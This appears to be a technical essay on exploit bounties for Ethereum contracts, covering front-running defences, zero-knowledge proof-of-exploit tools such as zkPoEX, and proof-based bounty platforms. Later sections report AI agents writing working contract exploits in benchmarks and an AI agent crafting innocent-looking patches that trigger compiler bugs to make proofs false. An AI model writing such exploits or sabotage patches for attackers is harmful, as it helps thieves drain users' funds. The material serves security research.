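In the paper's example, the bounty is $100,000, the period is one week, a new block appears every 15 seconds, and Δ is 100. A week then has 40,320 blocks, and the deposit is about $278. One commitment covers 101 of those blocks, so it has about a 1 in 400 chance of being in place at the right moment. That makes its expected return about $250, which is less than the deposit.

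This works only if the withholder can't predict when the honest claim will come. If he hears that a rival plans to claim within the next hour, he can cover that hour with three deposits, totaling $834. A popular bounty also needs a larger deposit, because each commitment is more likely to be useful to him. If the honest claim will probably come within a day instead of a week, the formula gives a deposit of about $1,950. The project therefore has to estimate how fast other people find bugs, which is also the hardest number to estimate in Hydra's pricing rule.

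When Hydra came out, Ethereum's CREATE2 instruction was planned but not yet available. The version of Hydra's defence that worked at the time needed a long chain of contract creations, and collecting a deposit cost about $50, compared with 75 cents using CREATE2. In their 2018 talk *Defeating front-runners with Submarine Sends*, Breidenbach and Kell acknowledged that the fees had made the earlier designs impractical. Ethereum has since added CREATE2.

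Submarine Commitments protect the bounty but not the money in the contract. The exploit becomes public in step 4, while the claim is still waiting to be included in a block. This is usually harmless for a Hydra contract, since a bug in only one version can't release any money. If the $10 million contract had only one version, a bot could use the exploit to take the $10 million instead of the bounty.

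### Private channels

A researcher can also keep a claim out of the mempool by sending it directly to someone who makes blocks. BlockSec's *SushiSwap Incident* (2024) faults the Sushi researcher for not doing so. *Escaping the Dark Forest*, by the researcher samczsun, describes an early example from a few weeks after Paradigm lost its $12,000. He had found a flaw that let anyone create a project's tokens for free and exchange them for the $9.6 million in its contract. With the project's permission, his group asked SparkPool, a company that made some of Ethereum's blocks, to include the rescue transactions without broadcasting them. SparkPool's engineers built a way to do this in about two hours. The group then waited through about 15 blocks, because only SparkPool had the transactions. Nobody front-ran the rescue, but SparkPool could have taken the $9.6 million itself.

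A private transaction usually goes to a specialised builder, which sends its finished block to a relay. The relay shows the validator only a summary of the block until the validator has signed, so that the validator can't steal from the transactions inside. In April 2023 a validator got round this protection. According to Flashbots (2023), the attacker used public trades to bait trading bots into sending private transactions, then made the relay reveal those transactions by signing an invalid block. Asymmetric Research's *Corrupt Commitments* puts the profit at $20 million to $30 million and describes a similar flaw the firm found in another relay in November 2024. Two brothers were later acquitted over the 2023 attack. According to *The 12-Second Relay Bug Behind the MIT MEV Acquittal* (Chowdhary, 2026), they were acquitted because the data they falsified had no effect on the relay's behaviour.

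A private channel stops an ordinary withholder, because he can't front-run a claim he never sees. It fails if he runs a builder or pays one for information. The researcher with the $10 million exploit would probably be safer using a private channel than the mempool, but she would have to trust the builder and the relay.

Threshold encryption would reduce that trust. Users encrypt their transactions, and the network fixes the order before enough members of a committee combine their shares of a key to decrypt them. If the encryption also hides which contract a transaction is for, neither a bot nor a withholder can react to a claim in time, unless enough of the committee colludes. EthCC's *Optimizing Commit-and-Reveal for Smart Contracts* (2025) says that developers are deploying such systems.

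### Proofs that name the claimant

A zero-knowledge proof can let a researcher claim a bounty in a single transaction without a bot copying the claim to take the reward. She proves a statement that includes her payment address, roughly "I know an exploit against this contract, and the reward goes to this address." The bounty contract verifies the proof and pays that address. If a bot copies the whole claim, it pays the transaction fee and the researcher still gets the reward. If it changes the address, the proof no longer matches the statement and the contract rejects it. To make a new proof, the bot would need the exploit, which the proof doesn't reveal. If the address were sent alongside the proof instead of being part of the statement, a bot could replace it.

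This also keeps the exploit out of the mempool, so nobody can replay it against the contract's deposits. But it doesn't stop an attacker who already has a qualifying bug from withholding it. He can prepare a proof in advance that names his own address, then submit it with a higher fee when the researcher's claim appears. Both proofs are valid, and the contract pays whichever comes first.

An attacker might do this even when the contract has only one version. He may have a bug that freezes deposits and be looking for one that steals them, or he may already have an exploit that steals everything and be waiting for customers to deposit more. A bounty that pays for a proof therefore still needs a hidden commitment or a private channel.

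Naming the claimant also helps only as long as nobody can forge proofs. Researchers at the Ethereum Foundation have warned that BN254, an elliptic curve used in many of Ethereum's zero-knowledge proofs, "should now be treated as insecure" (White, in *Assume it's cooked*). They didn't explain the weakness. One of them saw a "material chance" that a single forged proof could drain Tornado Cash, a privacy service that held about $491 million. Someone who could forge a proof for a bounty contract could name his own address and collect the reward without knowing any exploit or front-running anyone.

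## zkPoEX: proving an exploit against a live Ethereum contract

zkPoEX, short for "zero-knowledge proof of exploit", is a free tool for proving statements about a real Ethereum contract, with its current balances and every other contract it calls. A researcher needs this ability to claim a bounty with a proof. The tool began in 2023 as a demonstration on a toy contract, but by February 2026 its documentation described a rewrite that works on Ethereum's actual records at a chosen block. It produces only the proof, so the buyer and seller have to arrange any payment separately.

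### What a zkVM proves

Early proof systems needed a separate set of equations, called a circuit, for every program. A zkVM runs an ordinary program and produces a proof that the program ran correctly on hidden input. Its circuit describes a simple processor, usually one that uses the RISC-V instruction set, so the same circuit works for any program compiled for that processor.

In *Zero-knowledge proofs of software vulnerabilities*, Augot explains this with a chess puzzle. You know a move that gives checkmate and want to prove that you know it without revealing it.

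1. A developer writes the guest program, which is the program that the zkVM runs and proves. This one reads a board and a move, publishes the board, plays the move, and stops with an error unless the result is checkmate.
2. The host, an ordinary program on your computer, gives the guest the board and your move.
3. The zkVM runs the guest and records every instruction and every use of memory.
4. It turns this record into a proof that each step followed the processor's rules. For an addition, one of the equations requires the result to equal the sum of the two inputs.
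5. You send your opponent a receipt, which contains the proof and a journal of whatever the guest published. Here the journal holds only the board.
6. Your opponent checks the receipt against an identifier of the compiled guest program. This takes far less work than running the program again.

The guest program determines what the receipt proves. If the developer had left out the line that tests for checkmate, the receipt would still pass verification, but it would prove only that you know a legal move. A guest program that proves exploits needs a similar test for harm, which is much harder to write.

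### The hackathon version

Two developers, zkoranges and feder.eth, built the first zkPoEX at the ETHDenver hackathon, where it won first place in the decentralised finance track. RISC Zero, whose zkVM they used, described the design in *Revolutionizing DeFi Security*. The guest contained SputnikVM, a program that simulates Ethereum. The researcher supplied public data, including the balances and code of the accounts involved, and two secret inputs, the code of her attacking contract and the data she would send it.

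The guest then ran one re-entrancy attack, the type used against The DAO. It checked that the transaction succeeded and that the caller, the attacking contract and the target had three different addresses. The journal contained a hash of the public data, the fall in the target's balance, and a hash of the secrets, which served as a commitment to the exploit.

The team had to reduce the number of times the attacking contract called the target, and proving even this small attack still took about 4 minutes and 16 GB of memory on an Apple M1 Max.

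RustRepo's *zkPoEX*, a copy of the documentation from that time, describes the tool's aim as reporting live vulnerabilities. The hackathon version fell short of that aim. The guest accepted whatever account data the researcher supplied, so the project had to check for itself whether the hash in the journal matched Ethereum's actual state. The guest also didn't check whether the fall in the balance was wrongful.

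### How the rewritten tool works

The current version ties the proof to a block. Every Ethereum block contains a state root, a single hash that summarises all accounts' balances, code and stored data at that moment. Ethereum calculates it by hashing the records in small groups, then repeatedly hashing groups of those hashes until only one is left. A Merkle proof for a particular balance consists of the balance and the neighbouring hashes on the path up to the root. These are enough to show that the balance belongs to a given root, because a false balance would lead to a different one.

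The project's own repository, zkoranges' *zkPoEX*, describes the following process.

1. The researcher writes her exploit as a contract with a function named `exploit()` and chooses a block. The host compiles the contract and downloads the chain data it needs. The guest can't do this itself because, as Boundless' *How it works* notes about a similar tool, a zkVM guest has no network connection.
2. The guest checks the downloaded data against the block's state root, using Merkle proofs. If the researcher has changed a balance or a line of the target's code, this check fails.
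3. The guest places the hidden contract at an address that is empty at that block. It refuses to overwrite an existing contract, so the researcher can't swap the target for a weaker one.
4. It calls `exploit()` once in revm, another Ethereum simulator, under the rules that applied at that block.
5. It tests the result against a list of public assertions, which together form the predicate. If one of them is false, the researcher gets no proof.
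6. It writes the block's details and a hash of the assertions to the journal.
7. The project checks the receipt with its own copy of the assertions. Verification fails if the two lists differ.

Nothing goes to the live network. The proof shows only that some transaction would have had the stated effect from that starting point, not that anyone has carried out the attack.

These are the main assertions:

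| Assertion | What it requires |
|---|---|
| `balance:ADDRESS:FROM:TO` | An account's ether balance changes from one stated amount to another |
| `erc20:TOKEN:OWNER:FROM:TO` | The same, for a balance of a token |
| `transfer:TOKEN:FROM:TO:AMOUNT` | A stated amount of a token moves from one address to another |
| `slot:ADDRESS:SLOT:FROM:TO` | A value in a contract's storage changes from one stated value to another |
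| `no-deals` | The run used no artificial balances |

A "deal" in this tool is a balance that the researcher adds before the run. It can represent money that a real attacker could easily borrow, but it could also give the target money it doesn't have. The journal includes a hash of all the deals, so the researcher can't hide one.

### Proving the SushiSwap flaw

One of the repository's examples is the flaw in SushiSwap's router that bots exploited in April 2023. A router is a contract that carries out a trade through one or more pools of tokens. Users first have to give it permission, called an approval, to move a token out of their wallets, and many approve an unlimited amount.

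The router let any caller choose both the pool and the wallet that would pay. According to BlockSec, an attacker could write a fake pool contract and have the router trade with it. The router recorded the fake pool as the last one it had called. The fake pool then called back and requested payment from a stranger's wallet. The router checked only that the request came from the last pool it had called, so it sent the stranger's tokens to the attacker.

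A suitable predicate for the example would be that, starting from Ethereum's state at block 17007838, some contract can move 100 wrapped ether from the victim's wallet to the researcher's in a single call and without artificial balances. Wrapped ether is a token that represents ether one to one. The tool's grammar can express this predicate with `no-deals` and one `transfer` assertion.

The researcher first runs `explain`, which examines her exploit and helps her draft the assertions. She then runs `prove`, which produces `exploit.proof`. She sends this file and the assertions to the project, which runs `verify`. If the project changed the amount in its copy of the assertions from 100 to 200, verification would fail because the hashes would no longer match.

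The project sees:

- the chain, and the block's number, time, state root and basic fee settings;
- the assertions, including the token, the two wallets and the amount;
- how much gas the attack used;
- a hash of any deals;
- if the researcher used the tool's slow mode, possibly a hash of the sequence of calls and a summary of what changed.

It doesn't see the attacking contract or the data sent to it, so the fake pool and the false payment demand stay secret.

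zkoranges gives no proving times or memory requirements for the new version. It can use an Apple or NVIDIA graphics processor to speed up the work. The 4 minutes from 2023 are a poor guide, because that guest ran a different simulator on a toy contract and had no Merkle proofs to check.

### What Sushi could have done with the proof

zkoranges presents the tool as a way to avoid sending exploit code, which could leak through a hacked inbox or a dishonest employee and let someone drain the contract before a fix is ready. This is a real benefit while the two sides are still deciding whether to deal with each other. But engineers usually have to see a flaw before they can repair it, so in most cases the proof only postpones the moment when the researcher sends the details.

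The SushiSwap case was unusual because Sushi couldn't pause or upgrade the router, or cancel users' approvals. It could only warn users to withdraw their approvals, or use the flaw to move their tokens to safety. A proof would have been enough to justify the warning, but a rescue required the exploit itself. The security firm HYDN rescued more than $750,000 this way.

HYDN had reported the flaw before the bounty hunter did. If both had sent only proofs, Sushi would have had to see both exploits before paying, to check whether they had found the same flaw.

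The predicate also doesn't refer to the router. It shows that the victim's tokens are in danger, but the fault could lie in any contract the victim has approved. Sushi would have had to find out whether its own code was responsible.

### How a harmless transfer passes

Suppose the researcher secretly owns both wallets named in the predicate. Before the chosen block, she sends an ordinary transaction from the first wallet that approves an unused address to spend that wallet's wrapped ether. She then has zkPoEX place her "exploit" contract at that address. When the guest calls `exploit()`, the contract uses this approval to move 100 wrapped ether from the first wallet to the second.

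Every check succeeds. The block is real, the approval is in Ethereum's records, no balances are artificial, and exactly 100 wrapped ether moves between the stated addresses. But the researcher has only moved her own money, and the transfer did not involve SushiSwap's router.

The words "the victim's wallet" in the written predicate imply that the owner didn't agree to the transfer, but the assertion contains only an address, and the grammar has no way to express this. Another assertion, `not-owner`, seems meant to exclude an attacker who already controls the contract, but it wouldn't help here, because the wallet's owner gave permission by approving the address.

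A better predicate would use a wallet that the project controls. Sushi could have put one wrapped ether in a new wallet and approved only the router to spend it. A proof that some contract can move that ether to another address would then point to a flaw in the router's code, unless the token was broken or someone had stolen the wallet's key.

For the $10 million contract, the project could require the balance to fall to zero in one call. No honest customer could do that, since no single customer owns all the deposits. But an exploit that can steal only $9 million wouldn't meet this condition. The project would probably prefer "at least $1 million more than the attacker is owed", but the listed assertions use exact amounts and can't express "at least" or "owed". So although the proof establishes that the effect is possible, a person at the project has to read each set of assertions and decide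 whether the effect is harmful.

Ordinary software usually has no public balance to test, so *Cheesecloth* (Cuéllar, Harris and colleagues, 2023) develops other ways to state the harm in a zero-knowledge proof, including one for programs that leak information.

### Real blocks and invented ones

The guest can check that a balance belongs to a state root, but not that the root comes from the real Ethereum blockchain. A dishonest researcher could create a private copy of the blockchain in which the victim had approved her address, calculate its state root, and obtain a valid receipt. To catch this, the project has to compare the root in the journal with the one in the real block. It can get the real root from its own Ethereum node or use the `verify` command to fetch it from a data provider, which the project then has to trust.

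A proof about a real block can also be out of date. A proof about block 17007838 would still verify today, years after the bots took the money. *Constraint-Level Design of zkEVMs*, a survey of related systems by Hassanzadeh-Nazarabadi and Taheri-Boshrooyeh (2026), states that a valid proof guarantees that the exploit would work if replayed on the blockchain. I think this is too strong, since the guarantee holds only if the relevant balances, approvals and code haven't changed since that block. A project should ask for a proof about a recent block, and may need another if deposits move during the negotiations.

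The project can also send the researcher a fresh random number to include in the journal. This shows that she made the receipt after receiving the number, so nobody can pass off an old receipt as new. The project still has to check separately that the block is recent.

### Attacks that zkPoEX can't prove

zkPoEX runs a single call to `exploit()`. This covers more attacks than it might seem to, because a contract can call many others, borrow money and repay it, all within one transaction. The SushiSwap attack and most re-entrancy attacks fit easily.

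zkPoEX has no direct way to represent the waiting period in an attack that spans several transactions. For example, to collect the same monthly reward twice, as in the flaw that Hydra would miss, the attacker has to deposit money in one transaction, wait a month, and collect the reward in another. zkPoEX also can't cover an attack that relies on something outside the blockchain, such as persuading a key-holder to sign a transaction.

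The tool also rejects any exploit that uses BLOCKHASH, an Ethereum instruction that returns the hash of a recent block. The state root doesn't authenticate those hashes, so a dishonest researcher could make one up. As a result, the tool can't prove an attack on a lottery that uses a block's hash to pick the winner.

These gaps matter to a project that wants to rely on proofs alone. A researcher whose attack takes a month would still have to send an ordinary report and hope to be paid, even though the flaw she found could be worth as much as one that can be exploited in a single transaction.

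### What the public outputs give away

The Ethereum Foundation's *zkEVM security overview* warns that many systems with "zk" in their names produce proofs without the zero-knowledge property. These systems were built to save other computers from repeating work, and their proofs might reveal parts of the hidden input. RISC Zero does intend to keep its inputs private. According to HackenProof's *RISC Zero zkVM*, the company's bounty programme covers ways to extract private inputs from a receipt, as well as smaller leaks such as how many processor steps the guest took.

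Even with a perfect zkVM, the journal can help the project find the flaw. Ethereum charges a set amount of gas for each operation, so the total can roughly identify the attack. If the journal shows that the exploit used 214,368 gas, the project's engineers could write attacks on each function they suspect, run them on a private copy of the blockchain, and compare the totals. A close match would show them where to look. The researcher can make this harder by adding pointless operations to her contract, but only if she thinks of it before she sends the proof.

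The assertions can reveal even more. In the SushiSwap example, they include the victim's wallet address and the token. Approvals are public, so anyone could list the contracts allowed to move that token from the wallet. One of them was a router Sushi had launched the day before the attack, and an experienced engineer would have examined it first. A `slot` assertion is riskier still, since it identifies the exact piece of stored data the attack changes.

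A researcher whose exploit steals money reveals the least about the flaw by stating only that money leaves the contract, because almost any flaw could cause that. But such a vague statement also makes it less clear that the effect is harmful.

### What the project still has to trust

If the project chooses the assertions carefully and checks the block, it no longer has to trust the researcher. It still relies on several pieces of software, including the guest program, which must carry out its checks correctly, and revm, which must behave exactly like Ethereum. If revm handled one rare instruction differently, a researcher could prove an attack that would fail on the live network.

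The compiler is another possible weak point. A zkVM proves what the compiled program did, so if the compiler mistranslates the source code, the proof can be valid but the result wrong. Tan, Chaliasos and Donaldson (2026), in *Proving the Wrong Program*, tested 88 known compiler bugs on SP1, another zkVM for RISC-V programs. In 48 cases, the guest published a wrong result. Existing projects were unlikely to trigger these bugs by accident, but an AI agent wrote innocent-looking patches that triggered a bug in 11 of 20 projects, at a typical cost of about $40 per project. Most of the patches only made the program fail on valid input, but four made it publish something false.

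A dishonest seller could try the same thing with zkPoEX by contributing a patch to the guest that looks like a small speed improvement but makes the compiled program skip an assertion. Reading the source code wouldn't reveal the problem. Tan and colleagues didn't test RISC Zero, and the seller would need a suitable bug in the compiler version zkPoEX uses, so the attack is hypothetical, though worth guarding against.

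The zkVM can also contain bugs, some of which would let a prover forge a proof. Wen, Ke and colleagues (2026) found 14 new bugs in six leading zkVMs in *Revealing Semantic Gaps in Zero-Knowledge Virtual Machines via Obligation-Targeted Semantic Fuzzing*, and the developers have since fixed all of them. RISC Zero's software also has a development mode that makes fake receipts for quick testing, but zkPoEX's `verify` command rejects them.

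### The proof-of-exploit tool

A second command-line tool, proof-of-exploit, avoids some of this trust but needs far more computing resources. It uses a zkEVM, whose equations describe Ethereum's own instructions. The proof therefore doesn't depend on a separate simulator such as revm, or on a compiler that translates the simulator for another processor. The equations could still be wrong. Hassanzadeh-Nazarabadi and Taheri-Boshrooyeh point out that Ethereum has more than 140 instructions and that formal checks of such equations have covered only some of those instructions.

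The predicate is also expressed differently, as a public challenge contract instead of a list of assertions. The contract stores a value called `isSolved` that starts as false. The researcher writes a hidden exploit contract, and the tool runs it in a new block on a private copy of the blockchain. The proof shows that the transaction changed `isSolved` to true. The verifier sees the chain, the block number, the state root and a hash of the challenge contract's code, and can use the tool to display the challenge's source.

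The challenge can contain any Ethereum code, so it can express conditions that zkPoEX's assertions can't. For the $10 million contract, the challenge could add up what every customer is owed, compare the total with the money the contract holds, and set `isSolved` to true only if at least $1 million is missing.

This freedom also makes mistakes easier to make. The template in the tool's documentation has a placeholder for the condition, followed by a line that sets `isSolved` to true. If someone forgets to fill in the placeholder, anybody can solve the challenge just by calling it. The project has to read the challenge as carefully as any other contract, especially if the researcher wrote it.

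The tool's example is a re-entrancy attack on an Ethereum test network, much like zkPoEX's first demonstration. Making a proof takes more than 200 GB of memory, over 12 times what the hackathon version needed. Ethereum's instructions work on very large numbers, and one use of its standard hash function can require about 150,000 equations. A researcher who rents a large enough server has to trust the server's owner with her exploit.

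## Platforms that tried to pay on a proof

A receipt from zkPoEX can convince a project that its contract is vulnerable, but at that point the project doesn't have the exploit and the researcher hasn't been paid. Under zkPoEX's 2023 plan, a committee would hold the reward. This would stop the project from spending the money elsewhere, but the researcher would have to rely on the committee, much as she would rely on the key-holders of an Immunefi Vault. RISC Zero expected the proof to give projects a reason to cooperate with whoever sent it. Several other developers tried to tie payment to the proof more directly.

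### 0xHacked and its balance changes

0xHacked, later renamed SecurFi, presented itself as a trustless platform where researchers could claim a bounty without disclosing any details. CriptoNoticias, a Spanish-language news site, describes a process much like zkPoEX's, in which a zkVM runs the researcher's attack contract from a chosen block. The researcher submits the proof and a record of the stored data that changed. The platform checks that the starting data is correct and calculates how much of each token every account gained or lost.

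This last step turns a technical proof into a claim a bounty manager can price, such as "this contract loses $2 million". But it has the same weakness as zkPoEX's assertions, since a change in balances may be a transfer the owner agreed to. The record of changed data is also a strong hint about where the flaw is.

SecurFi's *zkProver* (2023) let researchers make the proof on their own computers, although according to the instructions this might be very slow without a graphics processor. SecurFi also offered an online tool, but anyone who used it presumably had to upload the exploit and trust the company with it.

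It is unclear what would have triggered payment. A project that paid on the proof alone would have confirmed that its contract was broken without seeing the exploit. The platform called its meeting place a "war room" and said it wanted to encourage dialogue, which suggests that the two sides were meant to negotiate after the proof. There appears to be no public record of a paid claim. The developers opened the code repository in May 2023 and last changed it in June 2024, and it had 28 GitHub stars.

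### zkTripster and the time lock

tripster-hackers' *zkTripster* makes sure that the project eventually gets the exploit. It uses time-lock encryption, which keeps a file unreadable until a set moment and then lets anyone open it. One common method relies on a network of servers that publishes a new signature every few seconds. The signature for a given future moment also serves as the key to any file locked until then.

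The researcher proves that she has an exploit and puts the attack data under a time lock long enough for the project to repair the contract. The encryption can run inside the proof, so the project knows that the locked data contains a working exploit. To read the data sooner, the project pays her in ether.

The time lock also addresses a problem on the buyer's side. According to the zkTripster documentation, owners often find it cheaper to pay a researcher to keep quiet than to fix the flaw promptly, and thieves may find the flaw in the meantime. A researcher who has published a time-locked file can't sell her silence, because she can't stop the file from opening.

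However, a project that can pause its contract may prefer to wait. Suppose the $10 million contract earns $5,000 a day in fees and the lock lasts 30 days. Pausing the contract until the lock opens costs $150,000, and the project can then read the exploit for free. It has little reason to pay $1 million unless its customers would leave in the meantime. If a project can't pause or upgrade its contract, as with Sushi's router, the lock still opens on schedule and gives thieves a working attack.

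### Deadlines and extortion

Researchers who report flaws in ordinary software often set a deadline too, and publish the flaws when it passes. The deadline pressures the owner to fix them, and it stays the same whether or not the owner pays. Offering to cancel publication in return for money is much closer to blackmail.

zkTripster falls between the two. Payment doesn't stop publication, but a project that refuses to pay gets the exploit at the same moment as the thieves. Its owners could reasonably see that as a ransom demand. The researcher could soften it by adding a second locked copy that only the project can read and that opens a week before the public one. Payment would then buy an earlier start on the repair, and a project that didn't pay would still have a week.

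Existing platforms would probably reject either version. Immunefi prohibits extortion and threats of extortion, as well as publicly disclosing that a report about a particular project exists before that project has fixed the flaw and paid. Publishing a proof of exploit on a blockchain would break the disclosure rule even without a deadline.

The industry's use of the word "bounty" adds to the confusion, because it also covers offers to attackers. After an attacker took about $2.23 million from the trading network Hydration, the project offered a 10% "bounty" for returning the money, according to Molly White's *Hydration exploited for $2.23 million*. Immunefi has recommended the same share for people who report a critical flaw without stealing anything.

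The newer tool *Orchid Mantis* (unprovable, 2026) combines a zkVM proof with a time lock and a public log, but it appears to leave out payment. The developer labels it experimental, and it had three stars when a directory listed it in May 2026.

### A proof of the wrong thing

ar1as1, in *zk.egold.dev*, describes a "trustless" exploit market on Sepolia, an Ethereum test network whose coins have no real value. The researcher publishes a hash of her exploit details and a secret. The project's owner puts the bounty in escrow. She then reveals the details and the secret, and the contract pays her once a zero-knowledge proof shows that they match the hash.

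That proof doesn't show that the exploit works. Someone could commit to meaningless text, persuade an owner to fund the escrow, then reveal the text and collect the money. The owner's only protection is to judge the claim before depositing, with only a hash to go on.

The proof also adds very little to an ordinary commitment, since an Ethereum contract can recompute a hash itself. The commitment could still help a researcher in a dispute over who found a flaw first.

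### CrudiTEE and the price of a key share

*CrudiTEE* describes a wallet design that pays anyone who proves they have stolen a share of a key. A valid claim is easy to define for a stolen key, so the paper can focus on how much to pay.

In its designers' toy example, a key is worth $3 and consists of three shares, each of which sells for $1 and costs the attacker $0.80 to steal. With no bounty, the attacker steals all three and makes $0.60. A flat reward of $3.01 would stop this, but it costs more than the key is worth. A reward of $1.01 per share is worse, because the attacker would steal all three and claim $3.03. The best reward is a flat $1.41 for any number of shares. The attacker then stops after the first share and makes $0.61, a cent more than from stealing the whole key.

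Attackers don't know in advance how long a theft will take, and the wallet's operator doesn't know the attackers' costs. CrudiTEE therefore models an attacker who decides after each step whether to continue or stop and claim the reward, and it looks for a reward that works across a range of costs. Unlike Hydra's pricing rule, it doesn't rely on competition from honest rivals to hurry the attacker, because he may be the only person who knows about the weakness.

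A valid claim also pauses the wallet while the operator replaces the shares. Users check for signatures they didn't authorise, and if they find any, the attacker forfeits the reward.

### Joining the proof to the payment

None of these systems appears to have carried out the complete sale with real money, although the necessary parts exist. The receipt has to establish three things about one hidden exploit *x* and one hidden key *k*:

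- running *x* from the blockchain's state at the chosen block satisfies the predicate;
- encrypting *x* under *k* gives the ciphertext *c*;
- H(*k*) = *h*.

Without the second condition, the researcher could prove a real exploit but encrypt and sell unrelated data. *Proving Circuit Functional Equivalence in Zero Knowledge* (2026) criticises earlier schemes for selling chip designs for the same flaw, since they didn't tie the proof to the design the buyer received. The first zkPoEX already published a hash of the hidden exploit, so a second proof could use that hash to show that *c* contains the same data.

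For the $10 million contract, the sale would go as follows.

1. The project publishes its predicate, a price of $1 million, and the guest program it will accept.
2. The researcher picks *k* and runs the guest program, which tests her exploit, encrypts it and hashes the key. The receipt includes *c*, *h* and her payment address.
3. She sends the receipt and the ciphertext to the project privately. If she published *c*, anyone could decrypt it after step 5.
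4. The project checks the receipt, the predicate and the block. It then locks $1 million in a contract that pays her address if the value behind *h* appears within 24 hours, and otherwise returns the money.
5. She reveals *k* and collects, and the project decrypts the exploit.

The encryption adds little computation compared with simulating Ethereum, because a typical exploit is small. The project gets a working attack but not necessarily an explanation of it. Its engineers can run the attack on a private copy of the blockchain and trace each call, which is usually enough to find the flaw.

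The project could still back out before step 4. To prevent that, it could fund in advance a contract that verifies receipts itself and locks the money for the first valid one. But then someone who forged a proof could collect $1 million without anyone reviewing it first. zkSecurity's *The First ZK Exploits Happened, and They Weren't What We Expected* describes two contracts whose developers had left out the last step of a proof system's setup. Friendly hackers took about $1.5 million from one of them, and someone drained 5 ether from the other.

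OtterSec's *Unfaithful Claims* (2026) reports a subtler mistake in six proof systems. In a modern proof, the prover answers a challenge computed by hashing everything fixed so far. These systems didn't always include the public claim in that hash, so a dishonest prover could see the challenge first and then choose a false claim to fit it. A bounty contract could require proofs from two unrelated systems, which would make forgery harder, but the researcher would have to make both proofs.

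### What the sale can't prevent

After the sale, the researcher can still use her exploit against the contract. The project could copy CrudiTEE and hold back half the reward until the repair is finished, then pay it only if nobody has robbed the contract. But someone else may find the same flaw. In October 2025 Xiao, Killian and colleagues had AI agents search recently launched contracts, and the agents found a flaw in one whose developer the team could not contact. Four days later a thief who had found it independently took about $1,000. Under a holdback, that theft would have made an honest researcher lose half her reward.

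Pausing the contract when a bug is claimed works better. ETHGlobal's *ProofOfHack* describes a hackathon project that does this. The contract's developers write a function that defines a hack, the researcher demonstrates one in a simulation on the blockchain, and the contract can then pause itself and pay her. A badly written definition would let anybody pause the contract and get paid for it.

Cryptography also can't stop the researcher from selling the exploit more than once, since she can copy the file. She would encrypt each buyer's copy with a different key, so that revealing one key wouldn't unlock the other copies. Some of these sales would be harmless or even useful, because if five projects run the same faulty code, all five need to know. But a buyer might be a thief, and she can't prove that she hasn't already sold to one.

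The project may also pay twice for one flaw because, as in the SushiSwap case, it can't compare exploits it hasn't seen. A single researcher could even write two attacks on the same bug and submit them under different names. To prevent this, an automatic bounty would have to close after its first payment and reopen only after the project fixes the bug.

### AI agents that write exploits

The danger of independent discovery grows as searching for bugs gets cheaper. Xiao and colleagues built the SCONE-bench benchmark from 405 contracts that thieves had exploited between 2020 and 2025. Each agent got a private copy of the blockchain and an hour to make a profit. Ten models together broke 207 contracts. Some of those attacks may have been in the models' training data, so the team looked separately at 34 contracts exploited after the models' knowledge cutoffs. The three best models broke 19 of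 them, for up to $4.6 million in simulated money, though two contracts accounted for 92% of the value.

Searching new contracts was less lucrative. The team ran two agents on 2,849 contracts with no known flaws, and each found two new flaws, worth $3,694 in total. Running one of the agents, GPT-5, cost $3,476, or $1.22 per contract, which left an average profit of $109 per exploit.

Agents did much worse on a harder test in *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (Peng, Wu and Zhou, 2026). It used 22 thefts that took place after mid-February 2026, after every model tested had been released. The agents got no hints and had to make a profit on a copy of the real blockchain. The best one identified 65% of the flaws, but none of the 110 attempts to exploit them succeeded.

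By June, agents were doing better on *CyberChainBench* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a test that gave them more help by identifying the faulty function and the type of flaw. On 200 past thefts, the best agent captured an average of 43.7% of the original thief's profit, with each case capped at 100%. It made $57.4 million in simulated money and cost $2.39 per case. Some of the thefts dated back to 2020, so the models may have seen descriptions of them.

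The three tests differ too much to show a trend. Their figures are probably too low for today's agents, because newer models have since come out. Thieves may already be using such tools. *When Verified Source Becomes Attack Input* (2026) cites the security company Halborn, which reported signs that an AI assistant was used in the 2025 theft of more than $120 million from the exchange Balancer.

Cheap agents also weaken the seller's position in a proof-based sale. A project that receives a proof knows it has a flaw, and the predicate may suggest where to look. Peng and colleagues cite an experiment in which human hints raised an agent's success rate at writing exploits from 65.2% to 95.7%. The details in a proof would usually be vaguer than those hints, but the project can afford many attempts. At $2.39 each, a thousand would cost $2,390, compared with a reward of $1 million. The researcher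 is safer if the money is locked before the project sees her proof.

### Could proofs filter out bad reports?

The developers of proof-of-exploit suggest that proofs could also help bounty managers screen large numbers of reports. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used download tool curl, estimated that fewer than 5% of the reports it received in 2025 were legitimate (Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026)). An open-source maintainer may need two to eight hours to deal with one report.

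Stenberg first tried simpler filters. According to LWN, he asked reporters to declare whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports people stopped admitting it. Banning reporters failed because they could open new accounts the next day. Public shaming helped a little. Curl finally closed its bounty at the start of February 2026.

Curl's later experience weakens the case for proofs as a filter. Stenberg (2026), in *High-Quality Chaos*, says that worthless AI reports stopped being a problem after curl returned to the reporting platform HackerOne in March, while the number of reports doubled compared with 2025. About 15% to 16% of reports now turn out to be real vulnerabilities, according to daily.dev's summary of his post, also titled *High-Quality Chaos*. Willison (2026), in *The pressure*, quotes Stenberg as saying that by May the team was getting more than one report a day, most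 of them long and detailed. A proof can screen out false claims, but curl's volunteers are now struggling with the number of credible reports.

Cheaper filters also exist for programmes that only want to reject junk:

- Mozilla's *Bug Bounty Program Updates 2026* (2026) requires a simple, reproducible test case before a report can earn a reward.
- Ethereum Foundation rules require a reproducible demonstration, and a reporter who leaves it out gets no refund.
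- HackenProof's *Zeko Protocol* programme charged $5 per report, required a minimum reputation score, and refused AI-written reports without code that runs. It received 198 reports and paid $7,700 in total.
- Cohen, in *Bug Bounty Submissions Should Require Deposits*, proposes a deposit of around $100, which honest reporters would get back even if they were mistaken.

A script that drains a private copy of the contract is about as good as a zero-knowledge proof for showing that an attack works, and the researcher doesn't need a powerful computer to make it. The proof is better only if she refuses to show the exploit before payment. Neither method detects duplicate reports automatically, but a manager can compare scripts, while two proofs of the same flaw may look unrelated.

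### Why so few people use these systems

The projects' few stars, abandoned repositories and lack of known payments suggest weak demand. None of the developers seems to have explained why their project didn't catch on, so any explanation has to come from comparing the projects with what people use instead.

Immunefi has the advantage of size. Its *Where 92% of Web3's Critical Bugs Are Reported* promises projects an audience of more than 83,000 researchers. A new platform starts with neither the researchers to attract projects nor the funded bounties to attract researchers. Immunefi also partly solves most of the problems that a proof would solve. The listing for its own bug bounty, for example, includes a vault, arbitration, staff who check reports, and a required demonstration of the exploit.

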